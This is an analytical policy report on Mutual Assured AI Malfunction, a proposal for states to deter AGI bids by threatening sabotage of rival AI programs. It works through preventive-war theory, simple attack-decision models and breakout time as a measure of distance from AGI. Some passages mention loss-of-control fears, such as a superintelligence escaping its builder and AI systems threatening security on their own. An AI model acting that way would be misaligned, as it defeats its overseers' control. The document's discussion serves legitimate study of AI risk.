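# Reassurance against Preventive Sabotage of National AI Programs near the AGI Threshold

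## The proposal to deter AGI projects by threatening sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal to deter any country from seizing dominance through artificial intelligence. States would announce, or let their rivals infer, that they will sabotage an AI project that comes too close to a level of capability they find intolerable. The proposal appeared in early 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. The name plays on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side strikes because the other could still destroy it in return.

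Any such arrangement, and any cruder version that states might drift into without a plan, depends on estimates of how far along the rival is. If those estimates are wrong, a government might attack a program that was nowhere near the danger point. The program's owners might prevent such an attack by showing how far off they are, but the disclosure might instead only help the attacker choose targets.

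### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled definition. Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, uses a common one: AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks. Superintelligence, or ASI, is a more advanced stage. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, defines it as AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* requires superiority only in strategically important domains, but in all of them. MAIM responds to fears of superintelligence, Stokes writes about AGI, and a government might fear something less capable than either. "AGI threshold" here covers all these cases. It means the level of capability at which a rival would judge a program an intolerable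 danger, and two states may put it in different places.

A preventive attack uses force or sabotage to stop a rival from becoming dangerous later. A preemptive attack responds to a strike that the attacker believes is about to come. Writers on MAIM blur the two. Hendrycks and Khoja speak of "preemptively" sabotaging AI projects, but they compare this to American efforts against Iran's nuclear development, which are preventive by the usual definition. Prevention leaves far more room for error, because the attacker has to judge what an unfinished program will one day be able to do, rather than what a rival is about to do with weapons it already has.

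Sabotage here means any deliberate disruption of a rival's AI program, from covert interference to open strikes on data centers. Reassurance means convincing a rival that one's program does not pose the danger the rival fears.

### Why states would threaten sabotage

The argument for MAIM starts from the threat that superintelligence could pose to states' survival. If a state builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, Hendrycks and Khoja expect that state to develop new weapons faster than anyone else can counter them, possibly including the means to neutralize a rival's nuclear deterrent. If the state loses control, the security of all states is in danger, according to the summary of the MAIM paper, posted as *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*. Hendrycks and Khoja add that even the builder's allies would have reason for grave concern.

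Since both outcomes are bad for everybody else, the builder's promise about how it will use the system does little to reassure them. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of Russia, which would take no comfort from an American assurance of peaceful use. They do not discuss what this implies for reassurance. If promises about use cannot calm a rival, the rival needs assurance that the other state does not have the capability and could not get it soon.

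On this account, an intelligence recursion would make a lead decisive. In a recursion, AI systems do AI research and build their successors fully autonomously, rather than only assisting people. This might turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody can close, and Hendrycks and Khoja point out that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* describes a nation close to superintelligence as a national security emergency for its rivals, who might threaten sabotage rather than cede power.

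The other premise is that sabotage would work. Frontier AI requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centers too large and hot to bury easily. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI labs remarkably lax, and they think powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would divert time and money from the race it is trying to win.

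In the proposal, these premises lead to the conclusion that capable states will threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence. In the posted summary, states "may preventively sabotage" competing projects; in the 2025 reply, they would likely *threaten* to. Threats that nobody carries out are much safer than attacks, and the premises alone do not establish which would occur. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an essay by Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, supplies the missing steps. The threatened state must prefer slowing down to fighting, and the threatening state must prefer the risk of war to domination by its rival.

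The essay also raises the question of whether MAIM is a forecast or a recommendation. A comment below it, defending the paper, describes MAIM as both. The forecast is that AI projects are exposed to sabotage and rivals have motives to exploit that, and the recommendation is that states should preserve this mutual vulnerability even as technology and security measures erode it.

The MAIM proposal arranges possible interventions on an escalation ladder, in order of severity. Espionage is the lowest step, since a state has to know what a rival is doing before it can object. The next steps are covert interference that degrades an AI project, open cyberattack, and physical attack on the infrastructure. The ladder is meant to communicate as well as to do damage. A state that starts low can signal growing alarm and give its rival time to stop.

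The proposal also asks for measures to keep all this stable, which Hendrycks and Khoja list in their reply:

- states make the ladder itself clear to one another;
- they tie AI disruption formally to concrete national security interests;
- they hold talks to clarify their red lines (the acts or capabilities that will trigger a response) and to revise them over time;
- they avoid hardening their AI projects against sabotage in ways that a rival could read as a drastic escalation;
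- they build transparency and verification, for instance by confirming where AI chips are and by using AI to help inspect data centers.

The simplest forms of MAIM need no treaty, but the more stable forms need verification and enforcement. Under those forms, a state would have evidence to show its rivals.

### Objections and replies

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, published an early critique, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, in March 2025. One of their objections is that a state has little reason to yield to the threat if halting its AI development would leave it about as badly off as losing its AI program in an attack. David Abecassis similarly argues that an attack would not hurt a determined rival enough to keep it from racing.

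Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can be useful even against a state that keeps racing to build AGI. Such a state must spend heavily to protect its projects from sabotage, which slows it down, and if it does this while refusing to talk, it confirms other states' suspicions. They also say the threat should apply to especially risky methods, such as fully automating AI research, so that the rival has a reason to choose safer ones.

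This last point is the strongest answer to the objection, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a successful bid for superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, its ordinary AI program is worth 30, and sabotage defeats nine bids in ten and leaves the bidder with nothing. Racing is then worth 10 on average. If the threat covers the whole AI program, yielding is worth 0, so the state races. If the threat covers only the recursion, the state holds back, because it then keeps its ordinary program, which is worth 30.

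But this assumes that the rival leaves a restrained program alone. Let *m* be the chance that it attacks by mistake and destroys the program. Holding back is now worth 30 × (1 − *m*), which falls to 10 when *m* reaches two thirds. Beyond that point, the threat pushes the state toward the race it was supposed to prevent. Real governments will not calculate this precisely, and a cautious one might give up on restraint at a much lower *m*. Still, the deterrent depends on the attacker's ability to tell restraint from a bid, and the restrained state has an interest in helping it do so.

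Another objection is that the threat may not be credible. Wildeford and Delaney name seven features that made MAD work, such as an unmistakable red line, visible incoming attacks and retaliation that is very likely to succeed. They find four missing in the AI case and the other three doubtful. Sabotage might fail, or the victim might rebuild elsewhere. The victim can also retaliate. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so a Chinese leader might decide that American dominance is a smaller risk than nuclear war.

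Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this criticism judges MAIM by the standards of a retaliatory system. MAIM works by disrupting the project, so it needs neither a surviving second-strike force nor public proof of who did the disrupting. This largely answers the comparison with MAD, but the fear of escalation remains because the sabotaged state can still retaliate. One of their own examples supports that fear. To show that deterrence can work without precise red lines, they cite American threats to use nuclear force in response to devastating cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, which no rival seems willing to test. If such a vague threat protects the American power grid, it may also protect American data centers.

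Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that superintelligence would bring domination. They argue that capabilities might grow without a sudden jump, that a country that is behind could steal the leader's models, and that nuclear forces might survive whatever the leader invents. When they wrote, they put China only about six months behind the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursive improvement might widen gaps that are small now, and that no government can rest its security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about automated research. The comment under the essay concedes that states would have less reason to attack if the gap were sure to stay small throughout. A state that wants to avoid sabotage might therefore try to show that its lead is modest, which is perhaps easier to support than the claim that it is far from superintelligence.

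Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis all suspect that governments might lack the foresight to notice the danger in time. Training AI models is a normal, lawful business, while firing missiles at data centers is considered unacceptable, and that would have to change before the threat was credible. Hendrycks and Khoja think that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on foreign AI projects or prepare attacks on them, and that Chinese analysts are as alert to these issues as American ones. They are probably right about the agencies, but agencies prepare such options routinely, and this doesn't show that a political leader would decide to use one.

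Critics also object to red lines, partly because AI may advance in small steps with no obvious place to draw one. Abecassis adds that a recursion might finish in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections it takes months to years. If it proves faster than that, they would have states agree on earlier red lines with wider margins, and they acknowledge that only transparency could make such lines enforceable.

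Rehman and his colleagues also call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja argue instead that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that disrupting it is self-defense. This argument assumes that the target is bidding for dominance, and it fails if the target is not.

The most important objection here is the RAND critics' warning that states might attack prematurely because of poor intelligence about a rival's progress. Another critic, Jason Ross Arnold, pointed out that AI development is hard to observe from outside. This is a problem in itself, since nobody can easily prove that a capability does not exist. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but deny that MAIM causes it. They argue that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would push states toward miscalculation in any race for superintelligence.

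Hendrycks and Khoja are partly right, because a frightened state may well attack even if its leaders have never read a paper on deterrence. But they also expect, and welcome, a shift in norms that would make disrupting a superintelligence project easy to justify at home and abroad. The easier sabotage is to justify, the less evidence a government will want before ordering it. Both camps see a role for verification. Hendrycks and Khoja want it to reduce miscalculation. Wildeford and Delaney list better verification technology among the things that could make MAIM workable, but they doubt that two governments with so little trust in each other will manage it.

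### Protect, threaten, reassure

Mueller, one of the RAND critics, names three ways a state can avert a preventive attack. It can protect its program by hardening, dispersing or hiding it, or by keeping spare capacity, so that an attack would probably fail. It can threaten the attacker, usually with retaliation, so that attacking would do the attacker too much harm. Or it can reassure the attacker, removing the reason to attack. RAND has continued to work on the wider subject. It published a collection of papers, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), and *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a way to get through the transition to AGI.

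These approaches can interfere with each other. Wildeford and Delaney sketch an American alternative to MAIM that combines protection with threats. The United States would commit in advance to massive retaliation, harden its AI development, and deliberately make its progress hard for an enemy to assess. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm coordination. The plan sacrifices reassurance, because secrecy that stops an attacker from finding the right building also stops a worried rival from learning that nothing threatening is inside.

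This report focuses on reassurance because only reassurance corrects the mistaken belief that leads to a mistaken attack. Strong defenses and a credible threat of retaliation protect a state that is racing for superintelligence just as well as one that is years away from it. Good reassurance would be available only to a state that is years away, since a state on the verge of the threshold should be unable to produce the same evidence. It is less clear whether any real evidence meets that standard.

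### The position in late 2026

MAIM began as an argument among researchers. In August 2026, a version of its central idea appeared in mainstream American policy writing with the roles reversed, so that China was ahead and the United States was considering whether to intervene.

In his CNAS report of 27 August, Stokes considers what Washington and Beijing would do if AGI were imminent or already existed. He does not forecast whether or when it will arrive. He describes four phases, from both states pursuing AGI to both having it, and warns that the phases may blur if AGI's arrival is neither sudden nor observable. His recommendations include a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to keep China from reaching AGI. He also wants Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets there first, to find a technically sophisticated way to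 track both the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems, and to open diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI.

The executive summary warns that the race could raise the risk of military conflict or disaster in several ways, but it does not call for bombing. The body of the report discusses the options in more detail, and most of the press coverage drew on it. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes on what a "laggard state" might do, including sabotage by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and on the possibility that cyberattacks would not provoke large-scale retaliation. Stokes is much more wary of military strikes. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, on the French technology site Developpez, quotes his judgment that they would be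 the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war. Wilkins also writes that the report assumes AGI is inevitable, which mistakes a stipulation for a prediction.

Stokes judges that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but is not the guiding aim of China's AI community the way it is in Silicon Valley, and may never become so. He calls China's approach a messy, still-developing mix. If the American government rehearses stopping a Chinese AGI program, as proposed, it would therefore have to consider whether the program it faces is pursuing AGI.

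At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such action. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) reported the remark in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), whose headline calls the idea extremely reckless. Guancha noted that a think-tank report is not a decision of the US government, but argued that discussing military strikes so openly in itself poisons the atmosphere. It also reported criticism from William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, who warned of a shooting war between two nuclear powers over how China might or might not use its data centers in the future.

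A harsher answer came from Hu Xijin, a retired newspaper editor with a large online following, who said he was writing as a private person. Hu (2026), in *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标*, proposed that China treat a strike on its data centers as a declaration of war. It should retaliate against American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific, and must also hit targets on American soil. He wanted a faster nuclear buildup to support this threat, and said that such strong language was meant to prevent the war. In Mueller's terms this is a pure case of threatening. Hu did not suggest that China might show how far it is from AGI. This fits his view that the American motive is hegemony, since such proof would not reassure a rival whose real complaint is China's growing strength.

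The US and Chinese governments, however, moved toward dialogue. Their leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, as Stokes notes in his introduction. On 24 September, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping was in Washington that week on a state visit. By the end of the visit, the governments had agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and on a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

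The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", a phrase used in the headline of Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The name overstates the subject. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which compares the American and Chinese texts, explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The Chinese text simply says AI. Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the new dialogue had begun.

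The two governments undertake, in the agreed text on AI, to exchange views and open a line for incidents. Neither undertaking requires a country to disclose how close its programs are to a danger point or at what point it would consider force. An incident line could help after something has gone wrong, for instance by letting one side deny that it caused a failure in the other's data center. Preventing a mistaken attack requires information earlier, while the potential attacker is still deciding. Some of the information that would reassure it, such as where the computing power is, what it is running and how quickly the work is moving, is also what a saboteur would most want to know, so it is unclear whether openness would prevent a mistaken attack or help guide one.

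## Why a state would attack first, and which attacks are mistakes

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that could foresee its probable outcome would both gain by agreeing to a similar settlement without fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the Stanford political scientist James Fearon, explains why sensible governments might still fail to agree. They may have private information about their strength and a reason to exaggerate it, or the settlement may depend on a promise that one side will later have no reason to keep. *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, an essay on AGI and war, takes a shorter version from Jackson and Morelli, in which rational states fight only if they can bear the losses and no enforceable agreement would benefit both.

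### The commitment problem

Preventive war comes from what political scientists call a commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger will be able to demand more later than it can now. It may sincerely offer to keep accepting today's terms, but nothing will hold it to that offer once it is stronger. Its rival foresees this and may prefer to fight while its odds are still good.

In an example with invented numbers, two states divide something worth 100 this year and another 100 next year. If they fight now, the winner takes both years' value and each side loses 20 from the war. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning now but only a 10% chance next year. Fighting now gives it an expected 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120. If it keeps the peace, its rival can give it at most 100 this year and will give it nothing next year, when the declining state could no longer credibly threaten a war in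 which it would expect to win 10 and lose 20. It therefore attacks now, because 120 is more than the 100 it could get from peace.

A split of 70 to 30 in both years would have given the declining state 140 and the rising state 60, compared with 120 and 40 from the war. Both would sign that deal, but the rising state would break it in the second year.

The result changes if the declining state's chance of winning falls only to 50%. A war next year would still be worth 50 − 20 = 30 to it, so its rival has to leave it at least that much. Peace can now bring it up to 130, more than the 120 from fighting. A central point of Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) is that a state prefers war only if the shift in power is large and fast compared with what the two sides save by not fighting.

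Under MAIM's assumptions, superintelligence would be an extreme case. A rival might lose nearly all its bargaining power within months, and no present concession could make up for that. The theory also suggests that evidence that a state is still far from superintelligence can remove the reason to fight this year, because it shows that the shift in power is not about to happen. This evidence doesn't make the stronger state's future promises any more believable, so the state has to show it again next year.

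### When the rival cannot see the program

In these models, both sides can see the power shift coming, as they could with economic growth. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro pointed out in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most large, fast shifts come from a state's decision to build weapons. If a rival could observe that decision, it would threaten a preventive war, and the state would usually decide not to build, so full visibility leads to peace.

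The danger comes from investments in weapons that a rival might miss, because a government may hope to finish a weapon in secret and present it as an accomplished fact. Other governments know this, so they may strike on ambiguous evidence. Debs and Monteiro illustrate the argument with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no stockpiles of the weapons that had been the reason for war. In their model, states are more likely to attack a country that is not arming when preventive war is more effective, because an effective attack is worth ordering on weaker evidence, which is wrong more often.

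MAIM relies on the part of this theory in which a visible bid provokes a threat that stops it. If outsiders cannot tell what a data center is running, the part that ends in violence applies. Unlike the weapons programs in the model, AI will keep advancing because companies build stronger systems for commercial reasons, whatever their government intends. A restrained government therefore cannot simply show that it has no program. It has to show something about what is happening inside a program that everyone knows exists.

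### Three kinds of attack

An attack counts as a mistake here if the attacker would have held back had it known the facts. This does not depend on how carefully the attacker decided, so an attack based on the best available intelligence can still be a mistake.

| The attacker's judgment | Mistake? | What could prevent the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudged distance: it believes the rival is near the threshold, and the rival is not | Yes | Credible evidence of distance |
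| Overrated stakes: it is right that the rival is near, but AGI would bring the rival less than it fears | Yes | Better understanding of what AGI can do, or defenses against it |
| Accurate judgment: the rival is near and the loss would be as bad as feared | No | The rival stops, the two sides reach an enforceable agreement, or the attacker fears retaliation |

Evidence of how far a rival is from AGI can prevent an attack only if the would-be attacker has misjudged that distance. If a government judges the distance correctly but overrates the stakes, the evidence confirms its fears. If it judges both correctly, disclosure might even hasten the attack by removing its last doubts.

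Many real governments would exaggerate both the rival's progress and what AGI could do. Evidence that the rival is far from AGI works in this case too, because the reason to attack depends on both beliefs. Even a leader who is convinced that superintelligence would mean conquest has no reason to bomb a program that will not produce it.

Analysts disagree about how often states would misjudge a rival's distance from AGI. In the 2025 RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period before AGI in which states know little about each other's capabilities and intentions, and concludes that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. In the same volume, Miles Brundage sees the speed itself as the danger, because competitors under pressure neglect safety and security. If Kreps is right about how little states would know, they would need much more transparency.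 But speed is a poor way to provide it, since faster progress leaves less time to correct a wrong estimate.

### A rule for deciding to attack

A simple rule shows how strong the evidence of danger has to be before an attack pays. Let *p* be the attacker's belief that the rival will cross the threshold if left alone, *s* the chance that sabotage would stop it, *L* the attacker's loss if the rival crosses, and *C* the cost of attacking, including any expected retaliation. Doing nothing costs *pL* on average. Attacking costs *C* for certain, plus *p*(1 − *s*)*L* for the cases in which the sabotage fails. Attacking is therefore better when

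*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*.

Dividing by *sL* gives the trigger belief, *C*/(*sL*), the lowest probability of danger at which attacking is worthwhile. With *C* = 10, *L* = 100 and *s* = 0.5, it is 10/50, or 20%. So a government following this rule would attack a program even if it thought the program was 80% likely to be harmless.

An unreliable warning can easily push a government past that point. Suppose the government starts out believing there is a 10% chance that a program is dangerous. Its intelligence service raises an alarm for 80% of dangerous programs and 20% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 such programs, 100 are dangerous and produce 80 alarms, while the other 900 are harmless and produce 180. After an alarm, the chance that the program is dangerous is 80 out of 260, or about 31%. That is above the trigger belief, so the government attacks, even though about 69% of its alarms are false.

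The attacker still comes out ahead by its own accounting. It loses 2,600 by launching 260 attacks, but avoids losing 4,000 by stopping 40 of the 80 dangerous programs. It also attacks 180 harmless programs and destroys about half of them. The rule includes this damage only to the extent that the victims retaliate.

Better intelligence can reduce mistaken attacks, but it can also increase them. If false alarms fell from 20% to 5%, the attacker would strike only 45 harmless programs. If they rose to 40%, it would strike none, because an alarm would raise its belief that a program is dangerous to only 18%, too low to act on. Mistaken attacks are therefore most common when intelligence is just accurate enough for leaders to act on it.

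Now suppose that the accused state can respond to an alarm with evidence that its program is harmless. Nine in ten harmless programs could produce this evidence, and three in ten dangerous ones could fake it. Of the 260 programs that set off an alarm, 162 harmless and 24 dangerous ones pass this test. The attacker's estimate of the chance that a passing program is dangerous falls to about 13%, below the trigger for an attack. In this example, the evidence is enough to reassure the attacker even though dangerous programs can fake it fairly often. But 18 harmless programs fail the test along with 56 dangerous ones, and the attacker's estimate for this group rises to 76%. A state that cannot pass the test, or refuses to take it, is therefore worse off than if there were no test.

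In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after a false report circulated in the US military that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) says an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model to produce the report. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) says the analyst had misidentified the cargo, and notes that CNN's account rests on four anonymous sources.

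Biddle's title goes beyond these facts. Boarding the ship would have been a serious provocation, but a war would have required further decisions in Washington and Beijing. Karl Mueller, writing in the RAND collection, considers the historical evidence strong that wars do not start by accident. The incident is still a useful example of misjudgment, because a single misidentification reached operational planning. Officials found the error shortly before the planned operation, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026). A government that expected an intelligence recursion to finish within weeks would have less time to find such an error, and it would have nothing as simple to check as a ship's cargo.

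RAND also gave American players such a warning about AI in the exercise behind *Infinite Potential*. They first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the next turn, a leading American company asked for government support after passing a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI. The players stressed that the US government needs the capacity to understand frontier AI at home and abroad. That reaction was sensible, but the Chinese decision was a given in the scenario. A real government would have to work out whether the report was true and whether $200 billion was enough to reach AGI in that time.

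The rule treats the choice as now or never, but a government can often wait for better evidence, as long as a later attack would still work. It also assumes that successful sabotage is permanent. If sabotage delays a program by a year, it prevents only the harm that the delay prevents, and the victim may resume the work with more urgency and in better-hidden places. Finally, the rule treats the chance of success as fixed, but information that a state discloses to calm its rival may also help the rival target an attack.

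Even the starting belief of 10% depends on what both sides do. By Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, a credible threat should discourage some states from making a bid at all, which lowers the true share of dangerous programs. If the attacker doesn't lower its estimate to match, more of its attacks will be mistakes. The attacker may also overestimate its saboteurs or underestimate the victim's anger, and evidence that the program is far from AGI would not directly correct those errors.

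### What makes preventive attack more likely

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND apply the theory of preventive war to AGI in more detail in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They assume rapid technical progress and ask what political consequences would follow. Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, quotes their four variables in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*. Each corresponds roughly to a part of the rule above.

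- **The expected shift in power.** This covers most of *L*. Attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and more so if they expect the change to be fast and the first mover's lead to last. If AGI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind may believe it can catch up.
- **The effectiveness of preventive strategies.** This is *s*. If AGI depends on enormous concentrations of computing power, a few sites may be critical. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centers so that an attacker cannot stop the work by hitting a few of them.
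- **The costs of those strategies.** This is *C*. The largest cost is escalation, because a general war could bring about the same ruin that the attack was supposed to prevent.
- **The perceived inevitability of conflict.** Leaders may expect a stronger rival to attack them or to make excessive demands. This also belongs in *L*, since a rival's gain in power costs little if the rival is unlikely to use it against you.

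An earlier version of *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* examines three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is relatively more likely to fight to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The later version's abstract keeps the low estimate for war but makes the comparison about "preventive attacks". This matters because covert sabotage is an attack without being a war, so a low probability of war is weak evidence of how often states would try it.

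The finding about monopolies is plausible. A state that already has AGI knows what it has to lose, and it may expect the technology to make its attacks more effective and its rival's retaliation weaker. A state that is behind has to guess at all of this and would be attacking a stronger opponent. If the finding is right, states that are behind, including ones that would pose no threat for years, are the most exposed to mistaken attacks.

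A state that is behind may have little interest in attacking. Mueller suggests in the RAND collection that China might be content to follow closely behind the United States. Its leaders could let the Americans reach AGI first, steal the results, and put them to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private lab. A Chinese government that thought this way would see sabotage as counterproductive, even if it knew exactly how far the Americans had got.

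All four variables affect the decision to attack through what leaders believe. Clark argues that informing leaders about powerful AI, though it seems obviously right, has a risk, because leaders who come to see AGI as world-changing are also more likely to attack a rival over it. MAIM has the same problem, since its deterrent requires leaders to take superintelligence seriously, and leaders who do will act on weaker evidence.

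### Fearon's case that nuclear weapons limit the loss

In a chapter for the RAND collection, Fearon argues that AGI would not give its owner the power to conquer or freely coerce a state with nuclear weapons. If he is right, *L*, the loss a state would suffer if a rival reached AGI first, is much smaller for China, Russia or the United States than the case for sabotage assumes.

Nuclear weapons let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army, and the enemy has no reliable defense. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another one protected it. Today its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion, and the United States, despite its far larger forces, has not been able to coerce it into giving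 the arsenal up. By the same logic, explosive economic growth from AGI would not let a state overrun a nuclear-armed rival.

A state could escape this situation only if AGI gave it a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defense. Fearon considers both very unlikely. A first strike has to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps must all go right, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation under real conditions, so even a superintelligent planner could not reliably estimate its chance of success. Cyberattacks on command systems might work for a while, but the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the victim recovered. Missile defense faces decoys, unpredictable trajectories and weapons delivered without missiles. In both cases the threatened state can respond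 to new dangers, even without its own AGI.

Fearon accepts that AGI might make a first strike against a particular arsenal somewhat more promising, which would lead to a costly and risky arms race. It could also help a state seize less vital territory, and he mentions that better targeting might help China early in an attack on Taiwan. He worries more about terrorists with biological weapons and about propaganda that destroys trust within societies. But he does not think the prospect of wonder weapons or a sudden change in the balance of power justifies preventive attacks.

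Stokes reaches a similar view with a different argument. In his CNAS report, he argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence at a reasonable cost compared with other methods, and that it might sometimes fail to do so.

The table below shows how a smaller loss would change the trigger belief. The costs and chances of success are again invented. The steps follow MAIM's escalation ladder.

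| Form of attack | *C* | *s* | Trigger belief if *L* = 100 | Trigger belief if *L* = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert interference | 1 | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| Open cyberattack | 10 | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| Physical strike | 60 | 90% | 67% | Never pays |

The government whose belief rose to 31% after an alarm would choose covert interference or an open cyberattack if it feared a loss of 100, but would find only covert interference worthwhile if it feared a loss of 25. Fearon's argument is therefore much stronger against missile strikes than against quiet sabotage. Mueller makes a related point in the RAND collection. He argues that good defenses don't deter an attack that requires or risks little, because it may be worth trying even when it will probably fail. In the table, a government that fears a loss of 100 would interfere covertly even before an alarm, when its belief is still 10%. It would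 stand to lose more by interfering if the victim was likely to discover the interference and retaliate.

One possible reply to Fearon is Mueller's argument that stability depends less on what AGI can do than on what leaders believe it can do. Another is Brundage's warning that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it expects its rival to neutralize its nuclear deterrent. Fearon's point about testing also applies to both sides. The state with AGI should hesitate to launch a disarming strike because nobody can test one, but the threatened state cannot test whether its arsenal would survive, and it may not want to depend on its rival's caution. One premise Delaney collects from the debate is that China would expect to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone had superintelligence. If Beijing believes that, it might attack an American data center even if Fearon is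 right.

The nuclear argument also leaves a gap on loss of control. MAIM's supporters fear a superintelligence that escapes its builder as well as one that obeys it. Fearon writes that he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security on their own. A nuclear arsenal can deter a government with cities to lose, but it is hard to see how it would deter an AI system acting on its own. This part of *L* therefore remains even if the nuclear argument is strong.

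Frelinger and Mueller would change the numbers instead of trying to settle the argument. They propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, which would lower a rival's *s*, and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, which would lower America's own *L*. A country confident in such defenses could wait longer before acting on a warning.

The larger the loss an attacker fears, the stronger a state's evidence that it is far from AGI has to be. In the original example, with *L* = 100 and a belief of 31% after the alarm, the evidence has to be only about 1.8 times as likely to come from a harmless program as from a dangerous one. If the attacker puts the loss at 1,000, because it expects conquest or extinction, the belief that triggers an attack drops to 2%, and the evidence has to be about 22 times as likely to come from a harmless program.

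## Breakout time as a measure of distance from AGI

Nuclear negotiators measure how close a country is to a bomb by its breakout time, which is how long it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it started today with the equipment it has. We can measure a national AI program's distance from AGI the same way, as the shortest time in which the program could reach the threshold if its government decided now to try.

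Breakout time is how long a country would need to reach the AGI threshold if it made an all-out effort. A forecast, by contrast, is when a program will probably reach the threshold given its owners' plans, and a lead is how far one program is ahead of another. Suppose a country's AI companies will probably reach the threshold in four years (the forecast), six months before their foreign rivals (the lead). If the government seized all the country's chips tomorrow and put its best researchers on one project, it could get there in ten months (the breakout time).

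A nervous rival cares most about the ten-month breakout time, because a government can change its plans overnight. Stokes thinks AGI may never become Beijing's guiding aim. In that case, forecasts might put Chinese AGI very far off even though China's breakout time was short. To reassure others about its breakout time, a state has to show what it could do, which is harder than showing what it is doing.

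### Uranium and centrifuges

Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and bomb makers usually want about 90%. Centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium gas, and engineers count their effort in separative work units (SWU). The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as a "significant quantity", roughly what a first bomb might take. Making that much from natural uranium requires about 5,400 SWU. Breakout time is then

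(work needed for one significant quantity − work already done on the stock) ÷ (number of centrifuges × yearly output of each).

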